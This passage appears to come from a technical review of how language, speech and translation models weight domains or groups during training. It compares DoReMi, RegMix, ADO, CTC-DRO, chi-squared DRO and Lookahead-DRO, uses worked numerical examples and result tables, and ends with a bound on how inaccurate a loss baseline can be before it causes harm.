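In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts the loss on web text from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Their method uses neither DRO nor a difficulty baseline. They compared it with training on Pile-CC alone and with DoReMi's published weights, rescaled to the 17 domains of the Pile that were still available. Yuan and colleagues made similar comparisons with six times as much training data, and introduced ByDoRe, which adjusts a probability distribution over mixtures to improve the loss on validation data. Jiang and colleagues used DoReMi weights computed for their own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and added what they call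 the natural mixture, in which each domain's share is its share of the tokens.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on each study's own set of tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study and model size | Default or hand-set shares | Natural shares | Pile-CC only | DoReMi weights | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1 billion | 45.1 | – | 46.8 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
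| Yuan and colleagues, 1 billion | 45.8 | – | 47.8 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 124 million | 45.4 | 46.3 | – | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 1.3 billion | – | 58.5 | – | 57.5 | 59.0 |

DoReMi's weights beat the hand-set shares in all three rows that allow the comparison, though the difference is negligible at 124 million parameters. DoReMi's weights do no better than natural shares or web pages alone, neither of which requires a proxy. The Pile's default shares were apparently easy to beat, and much of DoReMi's advantage may come from adding web text. Liu and colleagues found that loss on Pile-CC predicted accuracy on most tasks better than loss on any other domain.

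Each of these studies promotes a competing method, and the differences are often small. Reusing old weights may also put DoReMi at a disadvantage, because the weights depend on the tokenizer and on which domains are present. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the weights may have made them worse.

Reusing published weights also doesn't test whether a new run would find the same ones. Yuan and colleagues plotted the weights during a DoReMi run and found that they swung widely from step to step. They attribute the swings to noise in the losses, since pretraining usually processes each text only once.

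In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the whole procedure on other data, training models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a public pretraining dataset. They compared each method with a baseline that used equal shares of each domain, measuring average perplexity across the domains (lower is better).

| Domains | Perplexity with equal shares | Change with DoReMi |
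|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven domains | 26.4 | +0.7 |

DoReMi was slightly better than equal shares in three settings and worse in three, twice by a wide margin. All three settings where it did worse include both code (GitHub) and web text (C4 and CommonCrawl), while none of the settings where it did better include both. Code and web text differ greatly in entropy, so a difficulty baseline should have been most useful in settings that include both.

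The score may exaggerate the failures because averaging perplexity gives more weight to hard domains, much as raw loss does. Suppose the perplexity is 5 on code and 67 on web text. A 10% improvement on web text lowers the average of the two by 3.35, while a 10% improvement on code lowers it by only 0.25. The two improvements are equal in log loss, which DoReMi uses.

Other methods were inconsistent too. DoGE, which gives more weight to domains whose gradients also reduce the loss on other domains, beat equal shares in only one setting. Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that such methods inaccurately model how training on one domain affects the rest. In their analysis, DoReMi leaves out these effects because it sets each domain's weight from that domain's own excess loss. Their method, Aioli, measures the effects during training and beat equal shares in all six settings, by 0.27 points on average.

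Two years later, the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes equal and proportional shares as strong baselines. It notes that the field has no standard evaluation, and that methods like DoReMi assume the best mixture for a small model is also good for a large one. DoReMi showed that training small models can produce a mixture better than a poor default, but the later tests give little reason to prefer its weights to simple ones.

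### Predicting a domain's reachable loss

A reference model requires its own training run, and its loss depends on the data mixture used to train it. Other researchers instead predict the reachable loss from scaling laws, which are simple formulas for how loss falls as models or datasets grow.

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) pruned a 7-billion-parameter model, removing parts of it to make models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, then trained the smaller models further to repair the damage. For each of seven domains, they fitted a scaling law to the losses of the original model family and used it to predict the loss that a model of the smaller size would have reached if trained from scratch. They used this predicted loss as the baseline.

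Trained with the original data shares, the pruned 1.3-billion-parameter model did better than its baseline on GitHub but much worse on C4. Pruning had preserved more of what the model knew about code, so further training on code was partly wasted. Xia and colleagues measured the validation loss on each domain at intervals, subtracted the baseline, set negative differences to zero, and updated the data shares by the same exponential rule as DoReMi. They clipped the difference for a whole domain rather than for each token, so scattered token losses did not create a false excess. They also changed the data shares directly, which avoided the mismatch between proxy and final model.

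The method gave better results on downstream tasks than training with the original data shares. However, C4 has a higher raw loss than GitHub as well as a higher excess loss, so raw loss would also have moved training from GitHub towards C4, perhaps too far. The comparison therefore supports adjusting the mixture more than it supports using the baseline. Changing the baseline to the losses of the original 7-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well, with slightly lower scores mainly on mathematics and coding.

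Jiang and colleagues fit the scaling laws during the training run itself, with no other models. Their formula for the loss on domain $g$ after $n$ training examples is

$$\hat L_g(n) = \varepsilon_g + \beta_g\, n^{-\gamma_g},$$

where $\varepsilon_g$ is the estimated irreducible loss, $\beta_g$ sets the size of the part that training can remove, and $\gamma_g$ describes how quickly it disappears. Differentiating gives the expected improvement from one more example:

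$$-\frac{d\hat L_g}{dn} = \frac{\gamma_g}{n}\,\big(\hat L_g(n) - \varepsilon_g\big).$$

The term in brackets is the excess loss. Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO) multiplies it by the learning speed, so a domain with a large excess gets little data if the model is learning it very slowly. Invented figures show how the criteria can disagree.

| Domain | Loss | Irreducible loss | Excess loss | Speed $\gamma$ | Excess × speed |
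|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Code | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Raw loss and excess loss both give more weight to web data, but one more code example brings twice the improvement of one more web example. ADO also accounts for each domain's natural share and how much of the recent data came from it. It favours the domains that improve fastest and does not optimise for the worst domain.

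The estimates are rough. Jiang and colleagues found that early forecasts of the final loss were too high in every domain, probably because the loss falls faster when the learning rate drops near the end of training. They refit the formulas regularly and need them to be accurate only a short time ahead. Refitting added about 20 minutes to a three-and-a-half-day run. ADO's advantage over natural shares was half a point at 1.3 billion parameters, and natural shares gave a slightly lower loss on the Pile's own validation data.

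### Evidence about the baseline alone

Most of these experiments compare complete methods for choosing a mixture. RegMix did well without a baseline, so a good result for a mixture is not in itself evidence that subtracting a baseline helps. Isolating the baseline's effect requires a comparison with a method that uses raw loss.

One such method, Online Data Mixing (ODM), adjusts the mixture during training and samples a domain more when its loss is high. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with 124-million-parameter models, ODM ended with a loss of 1.54 on GitHub, compared with 1.40 for ADO. The theory leads us to expect this neglect of predictable text. ODM's final mixture, as listed by Liu and colleagues, fits the same pattern. Its lowest shares are 1.6% for GitHub and 1.7% for mathematics problems, and its highest are 8.9% for Pile-CC and 6.7% for old books.

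But DoReMi, which uses a baseline, did not consistently give predictable text a larger share. In the same list, its share for GitHub is slightly higher, at 2.2%, and its share for mathematics is much lower, at 0.2%. A domain with a small share is not necessarily neglected, because a model may learn predictable text from few examples, after which the domain's excess loss is small. Judging whether a method treats easy domains well therefore requires looking at the losses on those domains, not just their shares.

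Accuracy on downstream tasks is also inconclusive. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models trained with DoReMi's weights scored 46.8%, against 45.0% with ODM's, but in the smaller models of Jiang and colleagues, DoReMi's weights gave 45.5% and ODM's gave 46.1%. ODM and ADO also differ in more than the baseline, so the baseline does not explain all of the gap on GitHub. Of these pretraining studies, only the 280-million-parameter ablation by Xie and colleagues removed the baseline and changed nothing else.

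## Experiments in speech recognition, translation and multitask learning

A difficulty baseline requires a model whose loss reflects how hard each group is. For text, this can be a bigram model or a small neural network. Raw losses also misled group DRO in speech recognition, but researchers there had no such model at hand, so they changed the adversary's rule instead. In translation and multitask learning, researchers tried both baselines and changes to the adversary's rule, sometimes together.

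### Why the loss in speech recognition depends on length

A speech recogniser receives short slices of audio, called frames, and outputs a shorter sequence of characters. The training data usually don't show when the speaker said each character, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a loss that doesn't require this information. For every frame, the model assigns a probability to each character and to a "blank", which stands for no output. An alignment assigns one of these symbols to every frame, and is turned into a transcript by merging adjacent repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all alignments that yield the correct transcript.

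If a recording has three frames and the transcript "ab", five alignments are valid: aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab, where the dash is the blank. An untrained model that gives each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3 in each frame gives each alignment a probability of 1/27, so the loss is $\log_2(27/5)$, or 2.4 bits. With the same transcript, the loss is 3.4 bits for six frames, where 70 of 729 alignments are valid, and 9.1 bits for twelve frames. Bartelds and colleagues explain that a longer recording has more valid alignments, but the probability of each one typically shrinks faster than their number grows.

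Group DRO compares the average loss per recording, so it gives more weight to languages with long recordings. Bartelds and colleagues found that it gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, even though Spanish was among the languages their models recognised best.

Group DRO can make recognition worse for languages with short recordings. In one set of six languages, the recordings in Min Nan, a Chinese language, were the shortest, averaging 2.6 seconds and 3.4 characters. Min Nan had the highest character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per 100 characters of the correct transcript. Its rate was 60.8% with average-loss training and 86.6% with group DRO. In another set, the German and English recordings averaged about 5 seconds, and those in the other four languages averaged 10 to 12. Group DRO raised the error rate from 5.4% to 27.6%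 on German and from 11.1% to 27.0% on English, but only from 7.2% to 8.4% on Spanish.

Length is only part of the problem, because languages and recording conditions also differ in irreducible loss. Bartelds and colleagues agree that the ideal quantity for group DRO would be the excess loss, corrected for length. They decided against a baseline because training separate models would add a lot of computation, and because they knew of no simple, reliable proxy for difficulty in speech comparable to the bigram model. The objection about computation is weaker for their main experiments, where each language had only an hour of training audio. Training one model per language would have processed about as much audio in total as one more multilingual run. But the loss of a model trained on a single hour might be a poor estimate of the loss a multilingual model can reach.

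Bartelds and colleagues tested the simplest correction for length, which is to divide each loss by the number of frames or output characters. They used MMS and XLS-R, two large models already trained on unlabelled speech in many languages, and trained them further. The table gives the highest error rate among the languages in the set that includes Min Nan. Error rates can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.

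| Training | Worst-language error, MMS | Worst-language error, XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 60.8% | 64.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.6% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO, loss per frame | 91.5% | 81.2% |
| Group DRO, loss per character | 170.7% | 119.9% |

Dividing the loss made the results worse. Bartelds and colleagues attribute this to smaller gradient updates from long recordings, which contain the most information. The division therefore changed both the group weights and the model's updates. Dividing the loss only when setting the group weights would have shown more clearly whether correcting for length is enough.

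### Matched batches and a smoothed update

Their own method, CTC-DRO, corrects for length in how it builds batches. Each batch contains about 50 seconds of audio from one language, which might be twenty short recordings in Min Nan or four long ones in Romanian. The algorithm sums the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, and it changes the weights only after processing at least one batch from every language. This evens out the amount of audio but not the length of the transcripts. On average in the data, 50 seconds of audio corresponds to about 650 characters in Spanish and about 220 in Japanese.

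The other change is to the rule for the weights, which becomes

$$q_g \propto q_g \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, L_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the $\alpha$ of CVaR. Compared with the group DRO update, the only new element is the division by $q_g + \alpha$. A group that already has a large weight gains less from the same loss, so its weight can stop growing before it has taken everything.

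We can work out where the weights settle if the losses stay constant. They stop changing when the exponent is the same for every group, which means that $q_g + \alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$. For $m$ groups whose weights sum to 1, this gives

$$q_g = \frac{L_g\,(1 + m\alpha)}{\sum_h L_h} - \alpha .$$

Suppose two groups have losses of 3 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The two values of $q_g + \alpha$ must then sum to 1.2 and be in the ratio 3 to 1, so they are 0.9 and 0.3, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Group DRO would end with weights of 1 and 0. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the weights approach 0.75 and 0.25, which are proportional to the losses. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the weights are 1 and 0, and for any larger value the formula gives the easier group a negative weight, which in practice means zero.

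With six languages, the effect of $\alpha$ is just as strong. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a language eventually loses all its weight only if its loss is below about 38% of the average, but at $\alpha = 1$ the threshold rises to 86%. Bartelds and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.5 and 1 using development data. In five of their 14 comparisons they chose 1, the value that protects easy languages least, so in those runs the protection must have come partly from stopping training before the weights settled.

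Smoothing limits how much favoring the wrong group can harm the others, but the weights still follow the raw loss. If the group with a loss of 3 has an irreducible loss of 2.9, and the group with a loss of 1 could get down to 0.2, the rule gives a weight of 0.8 to the first group, even though its loss can fall by only 0.1.

### Results with CTC-DRO

Bartelds and colleagues drew five sets of six languages from ML-SUPERB 2.0, a multilingual speech collection. Each set had two languages that earlier models recognised very well, two recognised very badly and two in between. They trained MMS and XLS-R on each set, then repeated the first two sets with more data, for 14 comparisons in total. Each entry below gives the error on the worst language, then the average error over all six.

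| Setting | Average loss | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, MMS | 60.8 / 23.4 | 86.6 / 30.5 | 56.8 / 22.9 |
| Set 3, XLS-R | 33.2 / 17.0 | 38.0 / 25.1 | 32.2 / 17.7 |
| Set 5, MMS | 90.0 / 26.0 | 62.2 / 29.2 | 57.5 / 24.3 |
| Set 2, XLS-R, more data | 97.2 / 28.0 | 102.9 / 44.0 | 51.4 / 18.8 |

Group DRO increased the average error in all 14 comparisons and the worst-language error, which it is meant to reduce, in seven of them. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all 14 and the lowest average error in 13. Its largest reductions were 47.1% in worst-language error and 32.9% in average error, both in the last row of the table. Its median reduction in worst-language error was about 21%.

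The smaller gains are less certain. Bartelds and colleagues repeated the experiments on two sets with four random seeds each. On set 3, CTC-DRO beat average-loss training in only half of the runs, and with XLS-R its mean error on the worst language was slightly higher, at 34.7% against 33.2%. On set 1 with XLS-R, it beat average-loss training in all four runs, by 18 points on average. They also chose CTC-DRO's settings from six combinations, using the error on the worst language in the development data. Group DRO had only two combinations, and average-loss training had no comparable settings to tune.

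In an experiment with 18 languages, CTC-DRO reduced the worst-language error by about 9% with both XLS-R and MMS when every language had an hour of data. The average error fell by 17% with XLS-R but rose by 3% with MMS.

An ablation on set 5 removed one component at a time.

| Training | Worst / average error, MMS | Worst / average error, XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 90.0 / 26.0 | 114.8 / 29.9 |
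| CTC-DRO | 57.5 / 24.3 | 71.5 / 23.8 |
| Without matched batches | 84.6 / 29.5 | 115.2 / 50.6 |
| Without smoothing | 102.1 / 97.9 | 194.2 / 61.4 |

Both components are necessary, and smoothing matters more. Without it, the MMS model got nearly every character wrong in all six languages, far worse than ordinary group DRO on the same set (62.2% and 29.2%). The matched batches may be the reason, because they replace a batch's mean loss with a sum several times larger, which would make the weights collapse onto one language even faster under the unsmoothed rule.

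When XLS-R was trained on this set with group DRO, the language weights moved between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and one language held almost all the weight for long periods. With CTC-DRO, only the weights for German and English ever fell below 0.1, and Japanese, which had the worst recognition, always had one of the two highest weights. Raw loss happened to be a useful guide here, since Japanese also had a high loss. None of these experiments measured how much better a rule based on excess loss would have done.

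### Translation: an adversary that stays near the training data

Multilingual translation has a similar imbalance between languages. One model translates between English and many other languages, some with millions of training sentences and some with a few thousand. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (Zhou, Levy and colleagues, 2021) treated each language pair as a group and used the log loss per token, so sentence length mattered less than in speech.

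They point out a weakness of group DRO that would remain even if all the losses were comparable. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs, and another has a loss of 1 on all three. Group DRO selects the second model because its worst loss is lower, although nearly everybody would choose the first. CVaR over groups also leaves out the losses of every group outside the worst fraction.

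Zhou and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose only weights $q$ that are close to the training shares $p$, as measured by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i p_i \left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right)^2 \le \rho .$$

The radius $\rho$ sets how far the adversary can go. At $\rho = 0$ the weights equal the training shares, which is average-loss training. As long as the limit is tight enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst case has a simple form:

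$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{mean} + \sqrt{2\rho \cdot \text{variance}},$$

where the mean and variance are those of the group losses under the training shares. The method thus penalises differences between groups, and every group's loss counts.

In the example, with equal shares, the first model has a mean loss of 0.433 and a variance of 0.222. At $\rho = 0.1$ its worst-case loss is $0.433 + \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.222} = 0.64$, because the adversary can raise the weight of the hard pair only from 0.33 to 0.54. The second model's loss has zero variance, so its worst-case loss equals its mean of 1.0. The method therefore selects the first model, as it does for any radius $\rho$ below about 0.72. At $\rho = 1$ the adversary can put all the weight on one pair, and the objective is again the same as in group DRO.

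The limit allows a small language's share to grow by a larger factor than a large language's. The share of a language that starts at $p$ can increase by at most $\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$. At $\rho = 0.05$, the adversary could raise Azerbaijani from 0.4% of one of the datasets to 2.4%, a factor of six, but Turkish only from 24% to about 37%.

Zhou and colleagues also changed how training applies the weights. Group DRO scales the update from each example, which they found worked badly with Transformers, as these are very sensitive to the learning rate. Their alternative, iterated best response, computes the adversary's weights once per pass over the data, draws a new training set in those proportions and then trains on it in the ordinary way. This would not work with group DRO, because each pass would consist of a single language pair.

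### Subtracting a baseline in translation

The method subtracts a baseline from each loss before the adversary chooses its weights. Zhou and colleagues took the baselines from a model trained on average loss, with the languages in either their natural shares or nearly equal shares. They describe the baselines as the minimum performance they want on each language pair, so the baselines are calibration constants in the sense of calibrated DRO rather than estimates of the lowest reachable loss. They say the method takes hardly more computation than ordinary training, but this leaves out the full training of the model that supplies the baselines.

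The training set from WMT, a standard data collection for translation research, had about 5 million sentences in German, French, Tamil and Turkish. The next table gives average BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). All the DRO methods in the table subtract a baseline.

| Training | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, natural shares | 23.99 | 19.87 |
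| Average loss, tuned shares | 24.76 | 20.29 |
| Group DRO, scaled updates | 23.38 | 19.01 |
| CVaR over groups, scaled updates | 23.97 | 19.82 |
| CVaR over groups, resampling | 24.52 | 19.82 |
| Chi-squared, scaled updates | 24.57 | 19.99 |
| Chi-squared, resampling | 25.06 | 20.72 |

In the row with tuned shares, small languages appear more often than in the data but less often than large ones. Only the complete method did better than tuned shares. Group DRO with a baseline still did worse than average-loss training with natural shares, so subtracting a baseline was not enough. Replacing CVaR with the chi-squared set improved results by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and resampling helped in three of the four comparisons.

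These averages do not measure worst-case performance. For Turkish, which made up 4% of the data, sampling all languages almost equally gave the best results in both directions, with a BLEU score of 16.44 for translation from English, against 15.53 for the chi-squared method. The new method's advantage was a smaller loss on German and French. BLEU scores also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to quality, so the language with the lowest score may not have the worst translations.

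An ablation on transcripts of TED talks compared different baselines. The models translated from English into eight languages, and average-loss training scored 21.46.

| Baseline | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.08 | 21.75 |
| From a model with natural shares | 22.21 | 22.13 |
| From a model with nearly equal shares | 21.37 | – |

Without a baseline, training with the restricted adversary improved on average-loss training by 0.62 points, and the better baseline added only 0.13. At $\rho = 0.1$, where the adversary was less restricted, the same baseline added 0.38. This difference is expected, because an adversary that must stay close to the training shares does less harm when it upweights the wrong language.

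The baseline from the model with nearly equal shares cancelled the whole gain. Some of the TED languages have only a few thousand sentences, and Zhou and colleagues explain that the model saw these sentences so often that it fitted them perfectly. This made the baselines for those languages far too low, so training gave the languages too much weight. On the WMT data, where even the smallest language had many more sentences, nearly equal shares produced the better baseline, at 20.62 against 20.34.

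Zhou and colleagues also plotted the adversary's weight on each language during training. Hindi, which had little data, had a high weight early on, but the weight fell once the model had learned the language. Korean kept a high weight throughout, despite making up 36% of its dataset. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the inherent uncertainty of translating between Korean and English, but a good baseline should remove that part of the loss. If these runs subtracted a baseline, as the main experiments did, Korean's loss must have stayed further above its baseline than the other languages' losses did, perhaps because the shared model learned Korean more slowly.

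Tencent used the method in a 2022 competition on translation between African languages, English and French. In *Tencent's Multilingual Machine Translation System for WMT22 Large-Scale African Languages*, Jiao, Tu and colleagues (2022) set $\rho$ to 0.1 and took the baselines from their average-loss model. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary training raised that model's average BLEU from 15.03 to 15.50, while 100,000 steps with DRO raised it to 16.71. Their final system, which also used other techniques, came first among the entries restricted to the organisers' data.

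The gains were largest where translation was already best. After DRO and some further training, translation improved by 2.5 points into English, 1.1 out of English and 1.0 between African languages. Jiao and colleagues conclude that with many source and target languages, the method is heavily biased towards the dominant ones. They did not run the method without a baseline.

### A penalty in place of a limit

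Another way to restrict the adversary is with a penalty. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*, which pretrains speech models on unlabelled audio. The model learns to predict codes for masked frames of a recording. Each frame's code is the index of the nearest vector in a codebook, a fixed random list of 1,024 reference vectors. Because the quality of pretraining depends on which codebook is drawn, the researchers trained on four at once and treated each as a group. All four groups contain the same recordings, with different labels.

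Their adversary maximises the weighted loss minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. With fixed losses, the solution is

$$q_g \propto \exp(L_g / \lambda).$$

At one point in training, the four losses were 3.41, 3.48, 3.42 and 3.58, and the weights were 0.23, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.28, matching the formula for $\lambda = 1$. In a run without the penalty, the losses were between 3.29 and 3.35, and the codebook with the highest loss had all the weight, although its loss was only 0.04 above the next highest.

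Khan and colleagues then trained the models further to recognise speech in five languages. The average word error rate was 8.9% after pretraining with equal weights, 9.1% with group DRO and no penalty, and 8.4% with $\lambda = 1$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 or 1.5 gave 8.6%. The half-point improvement over equal weights is surprising, since the weights at $\lambda = 1$ were so close to equal, and some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

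The method subtracts no baseline, which may be justified here. Prediction is usually harder when the recordings use more of a codebook's entries, and Khan and colleagues note that such codebooks may be better for learning. A high irreducible loss would then indicate richer labels, and subtracting a baseline would remove it from the comparison.

### Lookahead-DRO: does training still help?

In *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021) looked for a way to keep group DRO from getting stuck on a hard task without estimating its difficulty. In multitask learning, one model learns several tasks at once, and group DRO treats each task as a group.

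Group DRO gives the most weight to the task whose loss is highest now. Lookahead-DRO instead picks the weights that will make the highest loss as low as possible after the next update. It predicts the loss on task $i$ after a small step of training on task $j$ as

$$\ell_i - \lambda\, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j ,$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on task $i$, and $\lambda$ is here a small learning rate. The product of the gradients is positive if training on $j$ also helps $i$, and negative if it hurts. These predictions form a table, and the method solves it as a game between a trainer who picks the column and an adversary who picks the row. If several choices of weights are equally good for the trainer, it takes the most even one.

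Here is such a table for three invented tasks. The model can no longer improve on task A, and training on B or C helps only the task being trained on.

| Loss on | After a step on A | After a step on B | After a step on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Task B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Task C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The highest loss will be 3.0 whatever the trainer does, so all weightings are equally good and Lookahead-DRO gives each task a third of the weight. Group DRO would put all the weight on A. Lookahead-DRO would do the same if a step on A could still lower its loss to 2.9.

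The exact rule is therefore very sensitive to small changes. A loss of 2.999 in the top left cell would move all the weight to A, although A has almost nothing left to gain. Michel and colleagues found that a little noise in the table changed the weights dramatically. In practice they change the weights gradually, as group DRO does, so a tiny expected gain has little effect. They also compute the products of gradients only every 100 or 1,000 steps, because the products require a separate gradient for each task.

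They first tested Lookahead-DRO on an artificial problem in which each task is a point in the plane and the loss is the squared distance between that point and the model's prediction. Most points lie near $(-1, 0)$, with a single outlier at $(1, 0)$. The prediction cannot enter a circle of radius 1.25 around the outlier, so the outlier's loss is always at least 1.56. Once the prediction reaches the edge of the circle, moving along it does not improve group DRO's objective as long as the other losses are below 1.56, even though the loss of a task at $(-1, 0)$ could be as low as 0.56 there. Lookahead-DRO moved along the edge and reduced the other losses without increasing the outlier's loss.

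For a more realistic test, Michel and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. With a small network, Lookahead-DRO reached about the same accuracy as group DRO on the worst task and a higher average accuracy. The differences were smaller with larger networks. They conclude that the method is mainly useful when the model has too little capacity for its tasks. For each method, they reported the best combinations of worst-task and average accuracy on the test set, across all settings and stages of training. They tried nine settings for Lookahead-DRO and five for group DRO, which gave Lookahead-DRO more chances to produce a good combination.

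### A direct comparison with baselines

Michel and colleagues also trained language models on text in about 40 languages. English had 55 times as much data as Yorùbá, which had the least. For one method, group DRO with a baseline, they trained a separate model on each language and subtracted its loss. They compared this method with an alternative to subtraction and with the same algorithm without the baseline.

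For each language, they measured the percentage by which perplexity exceeded that of the separate model. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities is the excess loss in bits per token.

| Training | Worst perplexity | Worst excess perplexity | Worst excess loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.7 | 198.1% | 1.58 |
| Group DRO, raw loss | 35.1 | 286.7% | 1.95 |
| Group DRO with baseline | 50.7 | 168.5% | 1.42 |
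| Lookahead-DRO | 55.5 | 191.7% | 1.54 |

Subtracting the baseline lowered group DRO's worst excess loss by half a bit per token. Without the baseline, group DRO did worse on this measure than sampling all languages equally, because it gave too little weight to the predictable languages. That version did best on worst raw perplexity, which is what it optimises.

Michel and colleagues call Lookahead-DRO a close second on worst excess perplexity and recommend it because it does not need 39 additional models. On that measure, however, it improved on equal shares by only about a fifth as much as the baseline did. Its average perplexity was the best, at 23.6 against 23.9 for both equal shares and the baseline, but its worst perplexity was the highest in the table. For each method they kept the model with the best average validation loss, which may have disadvantaged all the methods that aim at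 the worst case.

### Subtraction and its alternatives

The three invented tasks have losses of 3, 2 and 1.2, as before, and we assume irreducible losses of 3, 1.2 and 1. The excess losses are then 0, 0.8 and 0.2, so training should concentrate on task B. The table shows how differently the remedies weight the tasks once the weights settle, assuming that the losses stay constant and the tasks have equal shares of the data.

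| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, raw loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Smoothed update, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Chi-squared set, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lookahead-DRO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chi-squared set, excess loss | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Group DRO, excess loss | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty, the smoothed update and the chi-squared set reduce the weight of A by a third to a half, but A still gets the most. All three add almost no computation, and they also guard against group DRO's other weakness, which is that it ignores every loss except the highest. They would also limit the damage from a wrong baseline. However, someone has to choose the constant, and the right value depends on how far apart the irreducible losses are.

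Only the two rules that use excess loss give B the most weight. The chi-squared set, which corresponds to the method of Zhou and colleagues, is the more cautious of the two. If A's baseline were 1 bit too low, A would have an excess loss of 1 bit, and group DRO would put all the weight on A, while the chi-squared set would still give B a weight of 0.39.

Lookahead-DRO falls between the two kinds of rule. It does not favour A once training on A has stopped helping, but it does not account for B having more to gain than C.

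*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) estimates the excess loss from gradients. Near its minimum, a loss curve is approximately a parabola, and a parabola with slope $g$ and curvature $h$ at a point is $g^2/(2h)$ above its minimum there. For example, the loss $5 + (\theta - 2)^2$ has slope 2 and curvature 2 at $\theta = 3$, so the formula gives an excess of 1, which leaves out the irreducible 5. The paper applies this formula to neural networks, using a rough estimate of the curvature from past gradients, and puts the result into the multiplicative rule of group DRO.

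The gradient on a small batch is not zero even at the minimum, so noise in the data could look like remaining excess loss. He and colleagues checked this on images of two handwritten digits, after assigning random labels to 60% of the examples for one of the two digits. Their estimates followed the actual distance between the current and final loss, up to a constant factor. In a similar test, group DRO quickly moved its weight to the task with random labels, while their method gave most of the weight to the clean task.

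*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) uses the rate of improvement in the opposite way to Lookahead-DRO. It chooses pretraining data for several target tasks and gives the most weight to the tasks that are improving most slowly, measured as the fall in loss divided by the loss. A task at its irreducible loss has a rate of zero, so it would attract weight much as it does under raw loss. Dividing by the loss also makes tasks with higher losses appear slower, because a fall of 0.03 counts as 1% for a task with a loss of 3 but as 3% for a task with a loss of 1.

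The rule can help, though, because Fan and colleagues adjust the shares of the training domains at the same time. A target task may be improving slowly because the current mixture contains little data relevant to it, and giving the task more weight then brings in more of that data. A task can therefore stall because the model has learned all it can or because the mixture lacks what the task needs. The rate of improvement is close to zero in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an estimate of the reachable loss.

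## How accurate the baseline must be

Every baseline is an estimate, and some are far from the true irreducible loss. Oren and colleagues noted of their bigram baselines that an error shared by all groups does no harm. The harm depends on how much the errors differ between groups.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, proved a bound on this harm. Let $L_g(f)$ be the loss of model $f$ on group $g$, $L_g^*$ the irreducible loss, and $b_g$ the baseline. The baseline's error is $e_g = b_g - L_g^*$, which is positive if the baseline is too high. Let $f^*$ be the model with the smallest worst-case excess loss, and $\hat f$ the model that training finds by minimising the largest $L_g - b_g$. Since $L_g - L_g^* = (L_g - b_g) + e_g$,

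$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_g\,[L_g(\hat f) - L_g^*] &\le \max_g\,[L_g(\hat f) - b_g] + \max_g e_g \\
&\le \max_g\,[L_g(f^*) - b_g] + \max_g e_g \\
&\le \max_g\,[L_g(f^*) - L_g^*] - \min_g e_g + \max_g e_g .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second step holds because no model does better than $\hat f$ against the baselines $b_g$. The other two steps replace each group's error $e_g$ with the largest or smallest error. So the worst excess loss of $\hat f$ is above the optimum by at most $\max e_g - \min e_g$, the spread of the errors.

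Zhang and colleagues give a similar bound, but it uses twice the largest error instead of the spread, so it doesn't account for shared errors cancelling.

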